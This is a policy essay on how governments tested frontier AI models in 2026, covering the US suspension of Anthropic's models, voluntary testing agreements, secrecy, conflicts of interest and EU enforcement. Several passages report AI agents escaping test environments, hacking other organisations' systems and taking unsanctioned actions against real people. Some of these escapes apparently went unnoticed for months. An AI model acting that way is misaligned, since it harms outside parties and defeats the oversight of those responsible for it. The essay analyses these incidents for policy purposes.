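In the weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government, UK AISI, private evaluators and the company's staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. None found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

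On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the government used export-control law to ban foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5. The ban applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the technique was to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company said this had exposed a few minor, known flaws that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without any workaround. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem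 down, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders had little to check the company's account against.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The company said CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government withdrew a product whose protections its own experts rated highly.

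Supporters of the ban can point out that it worked quickly. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Anthropic strengthened its filter and promised to give federal authorities its future frontier models before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But a developer that spends weeks helping government testers will expect their findings to count. If officials can ignore those findings without giving reasons, cooperation gives the developer little protection.

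### Access by consent

A developer can sign an agreement and still decide when testing starts. Google had promised safety tests before release, but Time reported in August 2025 that the company gave UK AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it that March. Sixty British politicians complained in an open letter, but UK AISI had no enforceable right to earlier access. The American agreements also have gaps. CAISI had announced agreements with five companies by May 2026, but Meta was not among them.

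The best argument for voluntary partnerships is that willing companies share more than a law could easily demand. A compelled developer might hand over only the finished product, while CAISI's partners often provide versions without safeguards and explain how their systems work. Developers also have a reason to invite back testers who find faults worth fixing.

That argument holds when both sides want to find the fault, but it is weaker when a finding could delay a valuable launch or reveal a mistake. Companies also consent less freely when the government can threaten them. Officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and the company's chief executive resisted, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. Under an ordinary licensing law, both sides would at least have known the rules and been able to appeal. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe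 releases through a legal process with clear rules.

### Thirty days or fewer

The order allows access for up to 30 days but sets no minimum. The Congressional Research Service warned that a review might be too short to find the risks.

The government's workload would depend on the number of models as well as the length of each review. Suppose five developers each submit a covered model every two months, and every review takes the full 30 days. The government would have to examine 30 models a year, an average of two and a half at a time. If CAISSI could spare half of the roughly 33 people its 2026 budget would support, each model would get six or seven testers, who would also have to build new tests in the same period.

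Several teams spent weeks examining Fable 5, and other companies still found a way round its safeguards. A longer review might have caught that technique, but no fixed period would catch every one, since Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find ways to defeat every safeguard in current use. The stronger reply to complaints about short review periods is therefore that testing can continue after release. The CAISI agreements allow this, and the flaws in ChatGPT Agent show that it is useful. Testing after release works for faults that a developer can repair on its own servers, but not for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies.

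### Who may publish

The partnership's rules are secret, as are its results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the August framework was still unpublished. On 9 September, 28 organisations had asked the president to release it. They ranged from Public Citizen, which campaigns for stricter regulation, to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns against it. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warned that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and encourage regulatory capture.

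Officials have good reasons to keep test questions and attack details secret, and developers would share less if their secrets might appear in a report. The coalition accepted that the government might withhold some parts. But the government could publish the definition of a covered model, the length of the review and the way to appeal without revealing test questions.

Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, complained to Nolan of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants the work in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Publishing the rules would help with both Thierer's concern about too much government control and Trahan's about too little public control.

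UK AISI shows that a tester can publish its findings without losing access. It published its results on Mythos Preview within weeks, and Anthropic later let it test Fable 5. In the US, the administration decided to halt publishing, so better contracts with developers would not have prevented the halt.

### Borrowed computers

Government testers who run a model on its developer's computers risk revealing their test questions to the developer. The developer can then change the model to pass the test without removing the danger. Testers also often need the developer's engineers to explain the results.

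Testers who work independently of the developer's controls take on risks. In UK AISI's hacking tests, models took unsanctioned actions, some aimed at real people who maintain software, after the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off filters against hacking. The institute is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring, Nolan reported. Irregular, a private evaluator, misconfigured a test environment, and a Meta model used the resulting internet access to break into another company's systems.

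Developers have made the same kind of mistake, so their computers are not reliably safer. A sensible division would have developers host most routine tests and governments run a few isolated laboratories for tests that use secret information. Those laboratories are expensive, and the June order provides no money to build them.

Agencies that use a model in their work depend on its developer even more. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in 2026 after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 by late June, during that dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). The executive order had just made the NSA director responsible for deciding which models had dangerous hacking abilities.

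### People who change sides

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025 and said he would give the money to charity. Geoffrey Irving moved the other way, becoming UK AISI's chief scientist after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

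None of this shows that anyone softened a finding. Research on finance suggests the danger is real but depends on the job. Jess Cornaggia and colleagues found in 2016 that credit analysts became more generous in rating companies that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later left for private law firms had generally pursued tougher cases. The incentives differ because a generous rating directly benefits the analyst's future employer, while pursuing tough cases lets a lawyer show skill to future employers.

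AI testers can impress a developer by breaking its model, but they may also hesitate to write a damaging report about a company they hope to join. A government could forbid testers to join a developer they had recently examined. A long ban would discourage people with the right skills from becoming testers, because there are only a few frontier developers. A ban of six months or a year, with a rule that testers stop working on a company once they begin talking to it about a job, would deal with the most obvious conflicts.

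### A testing centre close to the White House

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. By November, officials had asked staff to begin reporting informally to the White House.

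Critics have some reason to fear that officials will soften the centre's findings. An official who has just helped to arrange an accord will not welcome a test report that embarrasses one of its signatories. The president has taken a largely hands-off approach to AI safety and negotiates directly with the companies' leaders. He announced a new Super Intelligence Force days after meeting them, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

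Others argue that the centre will gain prominence and perhaps money, ABC News reported. A White House official told The Information that the move was made because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. This argument has some merit. The Commerce Department houses CAISI and also issued the June export controls, yet the testers' good opinion of Fable's safeguards had no visible effect on the controls. Staff who work near the people making such decisions might be able to correct mistakes.

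No extra money had arrived by November, and Congress would have to approve any large increase. Being part of the Commerce Department had also given the centre little protection, since its director was fired and it stopped publishing while there. UK AISI is also part of a government ministry but continues to publish.

The move therefore matters less than whether the testers can publish an unwelcome result and keep their jobs. The critics have the better case on that question, because the White House has offered no safeguards. Political pressure could also make findings harsher, since an administration in a dispute with one developer, as this one was with Anthropic, might want a reason to restrict that developer's products and not a rival's.

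### What the European Commission can demand

European officials don't need developers' consent. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand technical access to a model and appoint outside experts to evaluate it.

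By mid-October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to another report by The Next Web. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

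The companies may have a good legal defence, because the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the escapes. The Commission could answer that both companies already sell powerful models in the EU and must manage those models' risks. If the lawyers are right, the law would be weakest against harm that developers cause before release.

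Europe's power over American developers is also limited, because the threat of a European fine can't make an American company break American law. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access to Mythos after the June export order, while some early users, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept a preview version, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

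### Legal power or technical skill?

| Body | Legal power over models | Technical capacity | Main result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None | Strong | Tested Mythos Preview and published the results in the month of its release |
| CAISSI | None of its own, though other officials can impose export controls | Skilled but very small | Tested unreleased models, but stopped publishing |
| European Commission | Can evaluate models, restrict sales and impose fines | Limited, but can appoint experts | Questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped agents |

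UK AISI, which has technical skill but no legal power, has so far done better than the Commission, which has legal power. UK AISI helped developers fix faults and told the public what a new model could do while the Commission was still negotiating for access to the same model. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because UK AISI has been testing since 2023 and the Commission had held its main powers for only four months in December.

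The two bodies have also been asking different questions. Developers want to know whether outsiders can hijack their products, so they welcome skilled testers. They have much less reason to invite officials to study how their own agents escaped and why nobody noticed for months. The testing agreements cover models that developers choose to submit, and OpenAI's worst incidents happened before it had a model to submit. A government needs a law to obtain records of such incidents from an unwilling company.

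The Commission also needs people who can understand the answers. A developer could send it more technical documents than its staff can review, much as Boeing's safety papers overwhelmed the few FAA engineers who supervised the company. The Commission can hire outside experts, but many of the best ones work for developers or depend on them for access.

Britain would need much less time to create a legal right to demand access to models than the Commission would need to build an institute like UK AISI. If Parliament limited that right to cases where a developer refused a reasonable request, officials might seldom use it, and the voluntary work could continue. The United States lacks both a testing law and a large enough staff. Export controls are a poor substitute for a testing law, because the government can use them to force a developer to switch off a model but not to make the developer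 explain what went wrong.
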